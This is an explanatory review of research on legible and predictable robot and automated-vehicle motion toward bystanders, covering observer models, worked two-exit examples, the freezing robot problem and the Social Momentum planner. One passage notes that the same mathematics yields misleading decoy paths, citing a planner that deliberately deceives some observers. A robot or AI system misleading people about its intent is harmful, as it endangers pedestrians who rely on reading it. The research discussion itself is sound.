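# Legibility and predictability of robot motion toward pedestrians and other road users

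## Why bystanders need to read a robot's movements

Most people near delivery robots, cleaning machines and automated cars are not using them, but still have to guess what the machines will do next. Research on legible and predictable motion examines how a machine should move to make this easy. It draws on robotics, which usually deals with a robot arm or a wheeled base near a person, and on traffic research, which usually deals with a car and a pedestrian. As a result, its vocabulary is inconsistent. Markkula, Madigan, Nathanael and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, found that work on automated vehicles and human road users lacked shared models and terminology.

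### Two encounters

A woman walks down a corridor with no lanes, and a robot comes the other way. She has a few seconds to work out its passing side, meaning whether the two of them will go around each other on the left or the right. Meanwhile, the robot's software is predicting where she will go. If both move to the same side, both correct, and they may well correct in the same direction again. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) traces this "reciprocal dance" to a failure of prediction. The software misjudges where the person is going, the robot's motion surprises her, she reacts unpredictably, and the two sway back and forth for a moment. A wrong guess usually causes a delay of a second or two and some embarrassment. The consequences are more serious if she is on crutches or the robot is heavy.

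When a car with nobody in the driver's seat approaches a crossing with no traffic light, a pedestrian must judge whether it will yield. To do that, she has to work out whether its sensors have detected her and whether it is braking for her or for a bend beyond the crossing. If she misjudges, she may wait for a car that has already begun to yield, delaying them both, or step in front of one that isn't going to stop, which could kill her.

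People misread human drivers too. In 36 of 56 intersection crashes analyzed in Europe, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation (Habibovic and Davidsson, 2012, cited in de Winter and Dodou, 2022, *External human–machine interfaces*). Some wrongly thought the driver had seen them and would adjust, and others mistimed their crossing. Because the sample includes only crashes, it can't show how often people misread a car without a crash.

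Neither person knows what the machine is about to do (its intent), such as where it is heading, which side it will pass on or whether it will yield.

### Bystanders and users

Both are bystanders, meaning people near a robot or automated vehicle who neither use nor operate it and did not choose the encounter. In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorted the people around a robot into supervisors, operators, mechanics, teammates and bystanders. She expected supervisors, operators and mechanics to have a specialised display of what the system was doing. Teammates might not have one, and bystanders "certainly will not". But a bystander "needs some model of robot behavior", she wrote, because the bystander and the robot have to coexist in the same physical space.

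Researchers also use other names for these people. In *The Forgotten in HRI*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) proposed "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. They argued that human-robot interaction research had concentrated on laboratory studies and should explicitly include people who never sought an interaction. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) distinguished passers-by and bystanders from a robot's primary users, who in public settings may often be customers.

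A bystander lacks almost everything that helps a user understand a machine. An operator is trained, a passenger picks the destination, and a customer who has ordered lunch from a delivery robot knows it is coming to her. Someone walking past the same robot has had no training and doesn't know where it is going. She can't set its speed or make it keep more distance, and she can avoid it only by leaving the pavement. She may also be a young child, blind, or looking at her phone. She can learn the robot's intent only on the spot, from its movement and exterior. Measurements of how well people read robots can't settle whether her lack of choice gives her a moral claim on the company that runs the robot.

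### Finishing the task without hitting anyone

Social navigation is robot movement through spaces shared with people, with regard to their comfort and conventions as well as collisions. Mavrogiannis and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem. Each agent $i$, robot or person, picks the path $\tau_i$ that minimises

$$c_i(\tau_i) + \lambda_i\, c_i^s(\tau_i, \tilde{\tau}_{-i})$$

on condition that it hits neither the walls nor, as far as it can predict, anybody else. The term $c_i$ is the agent's private cost, for instance the time it takes to reach the goal. The term $c_i^s$ is a social cost, for instance intrusion on someone's personal space, and it depends on $\tilde{\tau}_{-i}$, the agent's predictions of where everyone else will go. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much the social cost counts. No agent knows the goals, costs or weights of the others.

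If a designer sets the robot's $\lambda_i$ to zero, the robot takes the path that minimizes the rest of the sum, among those on which it expects no collision. People who stop, press themselves against the wall or walk around the robot help it avoid collisions, but the sum leaves out their effort. The robot's log also leaves it out, recording only an on-time delivery with no contact.

The early robots RHINO and MINERVA, which guided visitors through museums in Bonn and Washington in 1997 and 1998, ran navigation software that treated people as obstacles that do not react. This worked well enough for them to serve thousands of tour requests, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that robots of this kind tend to hinder or block people's paths. Later software predicted people's movements. If such software models each walker separately and allows for everywhere each of them might go, the uncertainty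 can grow until no path seems safe and the robot halts, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Halting in the middle of a busy corridor avoids collisions but can still obstruct people.

People also accommodate robots on pavements. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study of delivery robots in crowded streets, found that people did so passively. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), which focuses on people with mobility disabilities, cites earlier observations to warn that such robots may become obstacles on walkways.

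Legibility could enter the formula in either term. It could lower the private cost, because a robot that makes its passing side obvious is less likely to keep swerving the same way as a pedestrian, and so arrives sooner. Or it could lower the social cost, if people benefit from it even when the robot arrives no sooner. If only the private cost matters, a designer loses nothing by dropping legibility wherever opaque motion is faster.

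Published evaluation schemes list clarity as a separate item. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) includes legibility among its eight principles, alongside safety, comfort, politeness and others, but notes that the principles overlap and that better legibility might improve safety and even comfort. The questionnaire in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) has people rate an encounter on five-level scales, with separate items for whether the robot nearly collided with them, whether it obstructed their path and whether its purpose was clear. Scoring clarity separately doesn't show that people value it for its own sake, since a person might care about it only because unclear robots tend to get in her way.

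### Legible motion and predictable motion

Motion is legible when it lets an observer infer an unknown intent quickly and confidently, and predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the intent expects. These definitions are slightly broader than those in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which apply to a robot moving towards a goal. The paper argued against a habit in the literature of treating legibility as an effect of predictable motion, which assumes that a robot makes its purpose clear by moving as people expect.

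Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain how legible motion differs from predictable motion. A motion is legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from watching it, and predictable if it matches the movement she expects when she already knows the goal.

In an unambiguous scene, the same motion can be both predictable and legible. If a robot reaches straight for the only cup on a table, anyone who knew the goal would have expected that path, and anyone who didn't can see at once where the hand is heading. If another cup stands close beside the first, the straight reach is just as predictable, but it reveals little because for much of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. A path that bends wide, away from the wrong cup, reveals the target early, but nobody who knew the target would have expected the detour.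 Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, which people make an effort to keep clear when someone else has to read it, whereas a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

A robot that is going to pass someone on the left in a corridor can drift across gradually, which is efficient, or move well over to the left while it is still far away. The early move is more legible but less predictable. In user studies, however, Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a motion beyond a threshold confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

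Their observer is also rather well placed to read the robot. She is collaborating with it on a shared task such as clearing a table, is watching it, and can see the objects it might reach for. A stranger in a corridor may not be looking, is moving herself, and may not know the robot's possible goals. The term "legible" also has more than one definition in the literature. Dragan and Srinivasa mention a 2013 definition by Lichtenthäler and Kirsch under which motion is legible only if it both expresses intent and matches expectation. Two experiments on "legible" robots may therefore have tested different things.

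### Implicit and explicit communication

Implicit communication is information that others read from speed, braking and position. Explicit communication is a signal made to inform others, such as a turn signal, a gesture, a horn or a display. Ordinary driving involves both. In Scholtz's example, a driver may judge whether the car in front will change lanes from its turn signal or from how it has been switching lanes so far.

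The boundary between implicit and explicit communication is not always clear. A car that brakes because it has to also informs pedestrians, even though no one designed the braking as a message. But engineers can also design movements for onlookers, and researchers have tried cars that tilt forward or move sideways within the lane to signal that they are going to stop. This still counts as implicit communication because pedestrians read it from the car's movement. It is not necessarily easy to understand, since a sideways movement within the lane is no more self-explanatory than an unfamiliar lamp.

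An external display is a light, text, symbol, projection or sound on the outside of an automated vehicle, used to communicate with other road users. Researchers call it an eHMI, for external human-machine interface, a term that de Winter and Dodou date to around 2016. Most of the displays tested either show what the vehicle is about to do or instruct the pedestrian, for example with the word WALK. A display can also show that the vehicle has detected somebody or that it is driving itself. An ADS marker lamp shows only that an automated driving system is in control, not what the vehicle will do next.

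An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, so no occupant has to watch the road. Adaptive cruise control is not an ADS, because a human still has to supervise it. A pedestrian at the kerb cannot see which kind of system a car is using. With an ADS engaged, the person behind the wheel may be awake and facing forward but paying no attention to the crossing, so a pedestrian cannot judge from her face what the car will do.

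### The "social interaction void"

Much of the case for external displays starts from the claim that removing the human driver also removes a way of communicating with other road users. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, wrote that replacing human drivers creates a "social interaction void". Their examples are a driver who waits for another driver to signal her through a turn at an unsignalled intersection on a busy street, and a pedestrian who gets a sign from the driver that it is safe to cross. As de Winter and Dodou describe it, others then argued that eye contact and gestures make encounters between drivers and pedestrians safe, that an automated car may have nobody in the driver's seat or somebody who isn't attending to traffic, and that the car therefore needs an external display as a substitute.

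This is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong in several ways. Pedestrians may not rely on drivers' faces. Critics note that explicit signals are rare in present traffic, and that darkness, sunglasses and windscreen glare often hide the driver's eyes. Pedestrians might also use eye contact when they can get it but manage well by judging the vehicle's speed and braking when they can't. Even if pedestrians do lose useful information when there is no driver, a display isn't necessarily the remedy, since earlier and firmer braking might do the same job.

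There is some evidence for a narrower version of this claim. de Winter and Dodou describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022) in which participants held down a key whenever they believed it was safe to cross. Eye contact from the driver had no effect while the car was far away, when participants could decide without it, but had a strong effect once the car was slowing down or waiting. If this carries over to the street, the absence of a driver deprives pedestrians of a little useful information, mainly late in the approach, when the car has slowed but might not stop. Key presses at a home computer are weak evidence for this, and field tests with apparently empty driver's seats provide more direct evidence.

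### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work uses an observer model, which is the robot's mathematical account of how a person infers its intent from what they see. Researchers can use such a model to prove, for example, that the most predictable path to a goal need not be the most legible one. But a proof can't establish that people in a corridor infer intent the way the model assumes. If they don't, motion that is legible according to the model may not be legible to them.

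Experiments can establish causes because the experimenter changes only the motion or the lamp, but their conditions are less realistic. According to de Winter and Dodou, most work on external displays had taken place online or in virtual reality, where participants have little to distract them, and most studies with real vehicles used simple settings such as parking lots and test tracks. The standard scene has one pedestrian and one car. A participant who has come to watch for a signal will probably notice it, so a positive result shows that people can use the signal when they attend to it, but not that they will use it in ordinary traffic.

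Researchers can run experiments on the road using Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden human controls a machine that participants take to be automated. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe one team that disguised the driver as a car seat, and another that put a dummy in the usual driver's seat while the real driver steered from the other side. Such studies are good for testing how people react to the absence of a visible driver, but poor for testing automated driving itself, because a human is driving.

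Street observation records how people act under real danger and time pressure, but it reveals less about their reasons. An observer can see that a pedestrian stopped, but often can't tell whether she had noticed the car. Rasouli and Tsotsos also regard observer bias as a major drawback of on-site observation. Video helps because several people can code the same footage, and some researchers interview people on the spot after recording them. Police reports describe the elements of an accident in detail but don't establish its underlying causes. In most street studies, researchers also don't assign the conditions, so an apparent difference between two robots may be due to the streets where they were observed.

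Surveys are the natural way to find out what people want and what they think is fair, but they are unreliable about behaviour because respondents misremember and some are not fully truthful. In a test of a light strip in a busy urban area, participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the display, yet most said they liked the idea of one (Cefkin and colleagues, 2019, as reported by de Winter and Dodou).

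Regulations show what an authority permits or requires, and the documents behind them may show why, but a rule requiring a lamp does not prove that pedestrians understand the lamp. Official texts can also leave open the points that researchers dispute. The International Organization for Standardization, whose standards are not themselves law, published a document on external signals in 2018. It recommends keeping new signals consistent with existing vehicle interfaces but, as de Winter and Dodou point out, makes no other recommendation about what they should look like.

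## Theory: how an observer infers a robot's goal from its path

To plan motion that people can read, a robot's software needs an observer model. Most work on legible motion starts from the model that Dragan and colleagues published in 2013 and Dragan and Srinivasa extended in 2014. In this model, the robot's intent is always to reach a goal, which is a place or an object. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the model's account of the observer and its way of scoring paths.

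### The principle of rational action

The model is based on the principle of rational action from developmental psychology. According to this principle, people, including infants, tend to see others' actions as aimed at a goal and expect them to pursue it efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people also apply the principle to robots, including a 2005 study in which infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot's motion.

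An observer can use the principle to infer a goal from an action, as when someone sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder and infers that he wants coffee. Legibility depends on this inference. Predictability depends on the reverse inference, from goal to action, as when someone who knows the man wants coffee expects him to go to the grinder.

The model measures efficiency with a cost function $C$, which gives every path $\xi$ a number that is lower for more efficient paths. In the simplest case, the cost is the path's length. $C$ represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's owner wants it to minimise. If the observer expects the robot to keep close to the wall, a path along the wall has a low cost even when it is longer than other paths.

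### From the cost of a path to a belief about the goal

The observer expects the cheapest path, but a slight departure from it wouldn't astonish her. The model therefore allows every path and makes costlier ones exponentially less likely:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Here $G$ is the goal. If cost is path length in metres with a coefficient of 1, each extra metre multiplies a path's likelihood by about 0.37. The most predictable motion maximises $P(\text{path} \mid G)$, so it is the path with the lowest cost.

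Legibility needs the reverse, $P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path so far})$. Suppose the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\, P(G)$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought goal $G$ was before the robot moved. The remaining term, $P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)$, is the probability of seeing this opening stretch if the robot is heading for $G$. The model adds up the probabilities of all the complete paths to $G$ that begin this way, and divides by the total for all paths from $S$ to $G$.

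Those sums are hard to compute. Dragan and Srinivasa replace each of them with a term for the best path alone, a shortcut they derive by treating the cost as quadratic. The result is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

$V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the best path from $Q$ to $G$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

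The exponents in the formula combine to measure the detour, $C[\xi_{S \to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)$, which is how much more the trip to $G$ now costs than the best route from the start would have. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer considers the one with the smallest detour most likely. Without subtracting $V_G(S)$, a goal would look likely just for being nearby.

A path's legibility score is the observer's belief in the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the journey with more weight on early moments:

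$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the journey's duration, so the first half of the journey accounts for three quarters of the score. A path that removes all doubt only in its last second scores badly. This seems right, since by then the robot is almost at its goal and the observer could have worked out the goal from the robot's position.

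### An example with two exits

A robot starts at (0, 0) in an open hall, with distances in metres, and is going to exit A at (2, 6), ahead and to the right. Exit B is at (−2, 6), ahead and to the left. The observer initially thinks both exits are equally likely and expects the robot to take short paths, so the cost of a path is its length, with a coefficient of 1.

Each exit is $\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} = 6.325$ m from the start. Because the exits are equally far away and equally likely, and the distance already covered is the same whichever one the robot wants, everything cancels except the distances still to go:

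$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_B - V_A)}}$$

Suppose the robot goes 2 m straight towards A. It is now at (0.632, 1.897), which is 4.325 m from A and $\sqrt{2.632^2 + 4.103^2} = 4.875$ m from B. The difference is 0.550, so the observer's belief in A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.550})$, or about 63%. The robot has taken the most efficient path for nearly a third of its journey, but her belief is still not far from the 50% of a pure guess.

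If the robot instead sets off at 45 degrees to the right, it is at (1.414, 1.414) after 2 m. It then has $\sqrt{0.586^2 + 4.586^2} = 4.623$ m left to A and $\sqrt{3.414^2 + 4.586^2} = 5.717$ m to B. The difference has grown to 1.094, so the probability that the goal is A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.094})$, or about 75%.

If the robot then goes straight to A, the whole path is 2 + 4.623 = 6.623 m, which is 0.3 m, or about 5%, longer than the direct route. At constant speed, the legibility score for the complete journey rises from about 0.66 to 0.72. Predictability falls, because an observer who already knew the robot was going to A would consider the swerve $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74, times as likely as the straight line.

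Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a path can become more legible by being likelier for the true goal or less likely for the others. The swerve makes the path less likely for the true goal, A, because it adds a 0.3 m detour. But it also raises the detour to B from 0.55 m to 1.39 m, and this larger increase makes the path more legible overall.

Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, notes that exaggeration, such as this swerve, is one of the principles of Disney animation, and that here it came out of the mathematics without anyone coding it as a strategy. The same mathematics can also produce misleading motion. If the robot set off at 45 degrees to the left before turning to A, the observer would be 75% confident that it was heading for B. Yammanuru and colleagues deliberately use this kind of decoy in a planner that informs some observers and deceives others.

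In the example, about 0.3 m of extra travel raises the observer's belief in the robot's actual goal by 12 percentage points. Whether the operator should accept this trade-off depends on what the observer can do with the knowledge, and on whether understanding the robot has value for her even when it doesn't change what she does.

### When legible and predictable motion coincide

By Bayes' rule, the path that best fits the true goal also reveals it best if that path would make little sense for any other goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give a corridor as an example. If a robot in the middle could be going to either end, moving directly towards one end takes it directly away from the other. After 2 m it is 2 m closer to its goal and 2 m farther from the alternative. On the same scale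 as before, the difference is 4 and the observer is already 98% sure of the true goal. No other 2 m of movement could make the observer surer, so exaggerating the motion would not help.

Legibility and predictability conflict when the goals lie in similar directions, and the conflict grows as the goals get closer together. If the two exits in the hall were 2 m apart instead of 4 m, an observer who had watched the robot drive 2 m straight towards A would be only 54% confident that A was its goal, and the robot would have to swerve more to make its goal equally clear.

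The most legible path can also be the most predictable one and still give the observer little information. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a robot with three possible goals side by side, heading for the middle one. Any exaggeration would suggest one of the outer goals, so the straight path is the most legible. If the hall had a third exit at (0, 6), between A and B, an observer who saw the robot go 2 m straight ahead would assign the middle exit a probability of about 37%. That is hardly more than before the robot moved, and no other 2 m start would raise it further. In such a scene, a designer would have to use something other than the path to tell her more.

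### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa's method starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the legibility score fastest. In the example they analyse, the cost function is the squared speed added up over the journey, which a straight path minimises. They prove that with two goals the adjustment never finishes. Moving any point of the path farther from the wrong goal always raises the score a little more, so the path keeps bowing outwards.

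This happens because the cost of the path already travelled, $C[\xi_{S \to Q}]$, is the same for every goal and so cancels out of the formula. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) also shows this. The robot can therefore take a detour of any length without lowering the observer's belief in A, as long as the detour would look even stranger on the way to B.

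In the two-exit hall, the belief has a ceiling, because the distances to A and B can never differ by more than the 4 m between them. But the model will still approve of absurd paths:

| Start of the path | Left to A | Left to B | Belief in A | Whole path to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m straight towards A | 4.325 m | 4.875 m | 63% | 6.32 m |
| 2 m at 45° to the right | 4.623 m | 5.717 m | 75% | 6.62 m |
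| 2 m at 90° to the right | 6.000 m | 7.211 m | 77% | 8.00 m |
| 8.49 m to (6, 6), well past A | 4.000 m | 8.000 m | 98% | 12.49 m |

Turning a full 90 degrees gains only two more percentage points and adds another 1.4 m to the journey. The path in the last row is worse, since the robot goes past the exit and stops 4 m beyond it. According to the model, the observer is almost certain that the robot's goal is A, but a real person would more likely conclude that it was broken or going somewhere else. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user tests, people shown a very exaggerated path were more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal.

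The remedy, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, introduced, is a trust region. The software still looks for the most legible path, but only among those whose cost stays below a cap:

$$\text{maximise legibility}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le \beta$$

While the path's cost is well under the cap, the adjustments continue unchanged. Once the cost reaches the cap, the software removes the part of each adjustment that would raise the cost, so the path can still change shape but can't become less predictable. With $\beta$ set at 7 m in the hall, for instance, the robot could make the 45-degree swerve but neither of the two larger detours.

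The designer has to find $\beta$ by testing paths on people to see when further exaggeration stops making the goal clearer to them. The best value may vary with the scene, since a more ambiguous scene calls for a larger departure from the expected path. Dragan and Srinivasa say that the cap keeps the software away from paths where the observer model's assumptions stop holding, but does not fix the model itself.

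Even a path under the cap can be unwelcome for other reasons. When Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost function that penalised closeness to obstacles, the software still moved the path much nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. If the obstacle is a person, that person may prefer a robot that keeps its distance, even if its goal is less clear.

### If the list of goals is wrong

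The model assumes that the observer and the robot's software have the same list of possible goals, which in the hall is A and B. Suppose there is also a door at (6, 6) that the observer knows about but that is missing from the software's list. The 45-degree swerve points straight at this door. If she thought all three goals equally likely at the start, then after 2 m of swerving she would give the door a probability of 50% and A 37%. If the robot had gone straight towards A, she would have given A 43%. So the swerve, which made the robot more legible when there were two exits, now makes it less legible than going straight.

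Wrong starting beliefs also mislead the observer. Someone who has seen the robot leave by B four times out of five starts out thinking there is a 20% chance it will leave by A. The straight start raises this to 30% and the swerve to 43%, so she still expects B either way.

The observer may also decide that none of her explanations fits. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adds this possibility to the model as one more hypothesis, which gives every behaviour the same low probability. In the paper's example, an observer thinks an office robot is delivering either coffee or mail. The original formula favours a very roundabout route for the coffee, because the robot would never take that route with the mail. With the extra hypothesis, the route mostly persuades the observer that she has misunderstood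 the robot. The paper concludes that "Inexplicable plans are also illegible", and that earlier work had in effect given the extra hypothesis a probability of zero.

The same addition handles the robot that went past exit A. Suppose the observer gives "something else" a small fixed weight, arbitrarily set here to 0.02, and gives each exit a weight of 0.5 times the likelihood of the path. After the 45-degree swerve, she assigns only 4% to "something else" and 72% to A. When the robot reaches (6, 6), she assigns 95% to "something else". This serves the same purpose as a trust region but is part of the observer model. However, the designer has to estimate how readily people give up on their first explanations, which is no easier than estimating $\beta$.

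Sreedharan and colleagues add that an observer who knows the robot is trying to communicate may forgive odd movements because she can attribute them to that attempt. Someone who works with the robot every day might do this, but a passer-by seeing it for the first time has less reason to.

### If the observer expects a different kind of path

The swerve is informative only because the observer expects short paths. If she believes that robots keep to the right wherever they are going, she considers a swerve to the right equally likely for both exits. Her belief then stays at 50%, and the robot travels the extra 0.3 m without making its goal clearer.

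Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for a bottle, and each described a different movement. One thought the robot would have to avoid knocking over the object next to the bottle with its large hand, while another expected it to move one joint at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa considered finding the right cost function one of the main problems left to solve.

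They suggested that the robot could learn the cost function from movements the observer demonstrates, or that the observer could get used to the robot until she expects what it does. Both approaches suit a person who shares a kitchen or workshop with the robot, but there is little opportunity for either with a bystander who meets it once on the pavement.

A designer could instead learn a general observer model from many people. In earlier methods, researchers wrote the observer model by hand. *SLOT-V* (2022) considers that adequate for work that was mainly about planning motion, but proposes learning a more sophisticated model from data. However, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the observer's true beliefs impractical to obtain directly, and substitutes an approximation that considers positions and ignores speed. Pedestrians probably use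 speed as well, for example when they see a robot slow down near a doorway.

The exponential rule can be quite inaccurate as a description of human choices, and researchers have adopted it for observers partly because it is convenient. In *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), people chose a route around an obstacle. With one route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group had two extra routes on the right, much like the existing one. The exponential rule treats every route as a separate option, so it predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%. Instead, 41% went left, as if people had seen the three similar routes as more or less one. These people were choosing paths rather than watching robots, and the shortcut of considering only the best path to each goal largely avoids counting near-duplicates.

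### If she can't see the path or isn't watching

The original model assumes that the observer sees the robot's position perfectly at all times. A real observer has a single viewpoint, and if she is off to the side of the hall, she may barely notice the robot swerving towards or away from her. Nikolaidis and colleagues dealt with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view and calculating costs there. When a robot arm reached for one of two bottles and the observer watched from the side, the software exaggerated the motion upwards instead of to the right, because the farther bottle appeared higher in her view. The new path was less legible to an observer with perfect sight. In a public place, where people watch from several directions, a path that is legible to one person may therefore give another little indication of the robot's goal.

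Nikolaidis and colleagues also analysed the case where something hides the robot for part of its path. The point where the robot reappears affects the observer's belief about its goal, but the shape of the hidden stretch does not. Their planner therefore exaggerates the path only where the observer can see it, and takes the robot straight through the hidden stretch. A planner that assumes the observer can always see the robot would make part of its detour out of sight, where it has no effect.

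Lack of attention has a simpler effect. Goyal and colleagues represent it by dividing the cost by a number $\lambda$, which is larger for a more distracted person. The calculations for the hall so far used $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$, the straight start produces a belief of 57% and the swerve 63%, so a distracted observer learns about as much from the swerve as an attentive one learned from the straight path. As $\lambda$ grows further, both beliefs fall towards 50%, and the swerve lengthens the robot's path while giving the observer little information. The observer will also usually be moving. If she is walking towards the robot, its path depends partly on hers, and she probably cares more about which side it will pass on than which exit it is heading for.

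## Theory: showing intent to people who are also moving

Pedestrians react to a robot they meet, and the robot has to react to them. Early navigation software did not account for how pedestrians react to the robot, so a robot could stop in a crowd it could have got through.

### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a robot's planner (the software that chooses its path) rates every way forward as unsafe once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity. The robot then halts or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) added that a usable path usually exists even then.

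Trautman and Krause argued that freezing has little to do with the forecast for each individual or with the uncertainty that builds up when the software allows for everywhere each person might go.

If three people walk side by side down a corridor with no gap wider than half a metre, a robot that needs 0.8 m will find no way through in a perfect forecast of where they would walk if it weren't there. In reality, two of them would probably move closer together and let it pass. The forecast misses this because it leaves out the robot's effect on them. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every system before 2010 worked this way, first predicting what people would do and then fitting the robot's path around them.

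The alternative is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The software gives each combination of paths a probability, which is lower when the combination brings two people, or a person and the robot, too close together.

Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on, and each is equally likely to move to the left or right wall. If the software predicts the person's movement separately from the robot's, the robot has a 50% chance of a collision on either side, so it stops. A joint prediction can instead give each colliding combination one fiftieth of the weight of the others, because people try not to collide. The chance of a collision then drops to 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, whichever wall the robot chooses, so it can pass on either side.

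That 2% holds only if the person takes whichever side the robot leaves her, which she can do only if she can tell which side it has chosen. The robot's first sideways movement therefore signals its choice, even if nobody designed it to. If she is reading her phone and misses the signal, the real risk may still be near 50%, because she won't know to make room for the robot.

Joint prediction can also make a robot rely too much on people moving out of its way. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, asked whether a planner could encourage people to cooperate with a robot. A planner that predicts people will make room will find more open paths than one that doesn't, but some of those paths are open only if people step aside. A low predicted chance of collision therefore doesn't show whether the robot or the people would avoid the collision.

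### Why passing side matters more than destination

A pedestrian in a corridor can tell almost at once which end a robot is heading for, but that doesn't help her get past it. In *Social Momentum*, Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper (2018) argued that among moving people a robot's destination isn't informative enough, because it leaves out how the robot and the people will interact. They proposed that the robot should instead communicate how it intends to avoid a collision.

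Making a robot's destination clearer can even hide which side it will pass on. A robot that drives straight down the middle of a corridor makes its destination as clear as it can, but doesn't show whether it will pass on the left or the right.

Pedestrians also read each other's gaze and head movements. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023) point out in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* that mobile robots lack these cues. A robot's path and speed therefore have to convey more. The paper cites studies in which people were more cautious when avoiding inanimate moving objects than when avoiding other people.

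A passing side is in one respect harder to signal than a destination, because it depends on both parties and can change partway through the encounter. The observer model in the previous section, by contrast, assumes that the robot's goal stays the same. If the robot clearly signals that it will pass along one wall and the pedestrian has already chosen that wall, the robot must either keep its course or signal the other wall.

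### Social Momentum

The Social Momentum planner measures how far two agents have settled on which side to pass each other. It uses angular momentum, a measure of rotation, because two people passing each other turn around the point between them.

Put a robot and a pedestrian 4 m apart, walking pace towards each other, each at 1 m/s. The midpoint is the origin, the robot is at (0, −2) and the pedestrian is at (0, 2). With a mass of 1 for each, the angular momentum about the midpoint is

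$$L = \sum (x\,v_y - y\,v_x)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are an agent's position and $v_x$ and $v_y$ its velocity. If both go straight, $L$ is 0. If each drifts to its own right at 0.2 m/s, the robot's velocity is (0.2, 1) and the pedestrian's is (−0.2, −1). Each contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so $L$ is 0.8. If they drift towards the same wall, the contributions are 0.4 and −0.4, which cancel.

| Robot's drift | Pedestrian's drift | $L$ | Outcome if they carry on |
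|---|---|---|---|
| Own right, 0.2 m/s | Own right, 0.2 m/s | 0.8 | Both keep right |
| Own right, 0.2 m/s | None | 0.4 | Both keep right, with less room |
| Own right, 0.2 m/s | Same wall, 0.2 m/s | 0 | Collision, no side agreed |
| Own left, 0.2 m/s | Own left, 0.2 m/s | −0.8 | Both keep left |
| None | Own right, 0.4 m/s | 0.8 | Both keep right |

The sign of $L$ gives the side. The magnitude of $L$ is half their relative speed multiplied by how far apart they would be at their closest if neither changed course. In the first row, their relative speed is 2.04 m/s and they would pass 0.78 m apart, which gives 0.8. The magnitude is larger when the drifts begin earlier, and would be only 0.4 if the same drifts began when the two were 2 m apart.

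In *Social Momentum*, the planner estimates which side each person seems to favour and picks an action that reinforces that preference. When the robot and the pedestrian are drifting towards the same wall, the planner assumes she will keep drifting and compares the robot's options. Doubling the robot's drift would bring $L$ to 0.4, and reversing it would bring $L$ to −0.8. Because −0.8 has the larger magnitude, the robot reverses its drift and leaves that side to her.

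If she reverses at the same moment, $L$ is 0 again and the two are still sidestepping into each other's way. A bigger movement by one of them can break the tie. If the robot had reversed at 0.3 m/s while she reversed at 0.2 m/s, $L$ would be −0.2, a slight lean towards keeping left that both could then reinforce.

Social Momentum moves the robot as far over as it can. *Winding Through* (Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes this behaviour as legible and well received, but undesirable in a dense crowd with little room to manoeuvre. Social Momentum also plans only one step ahead.

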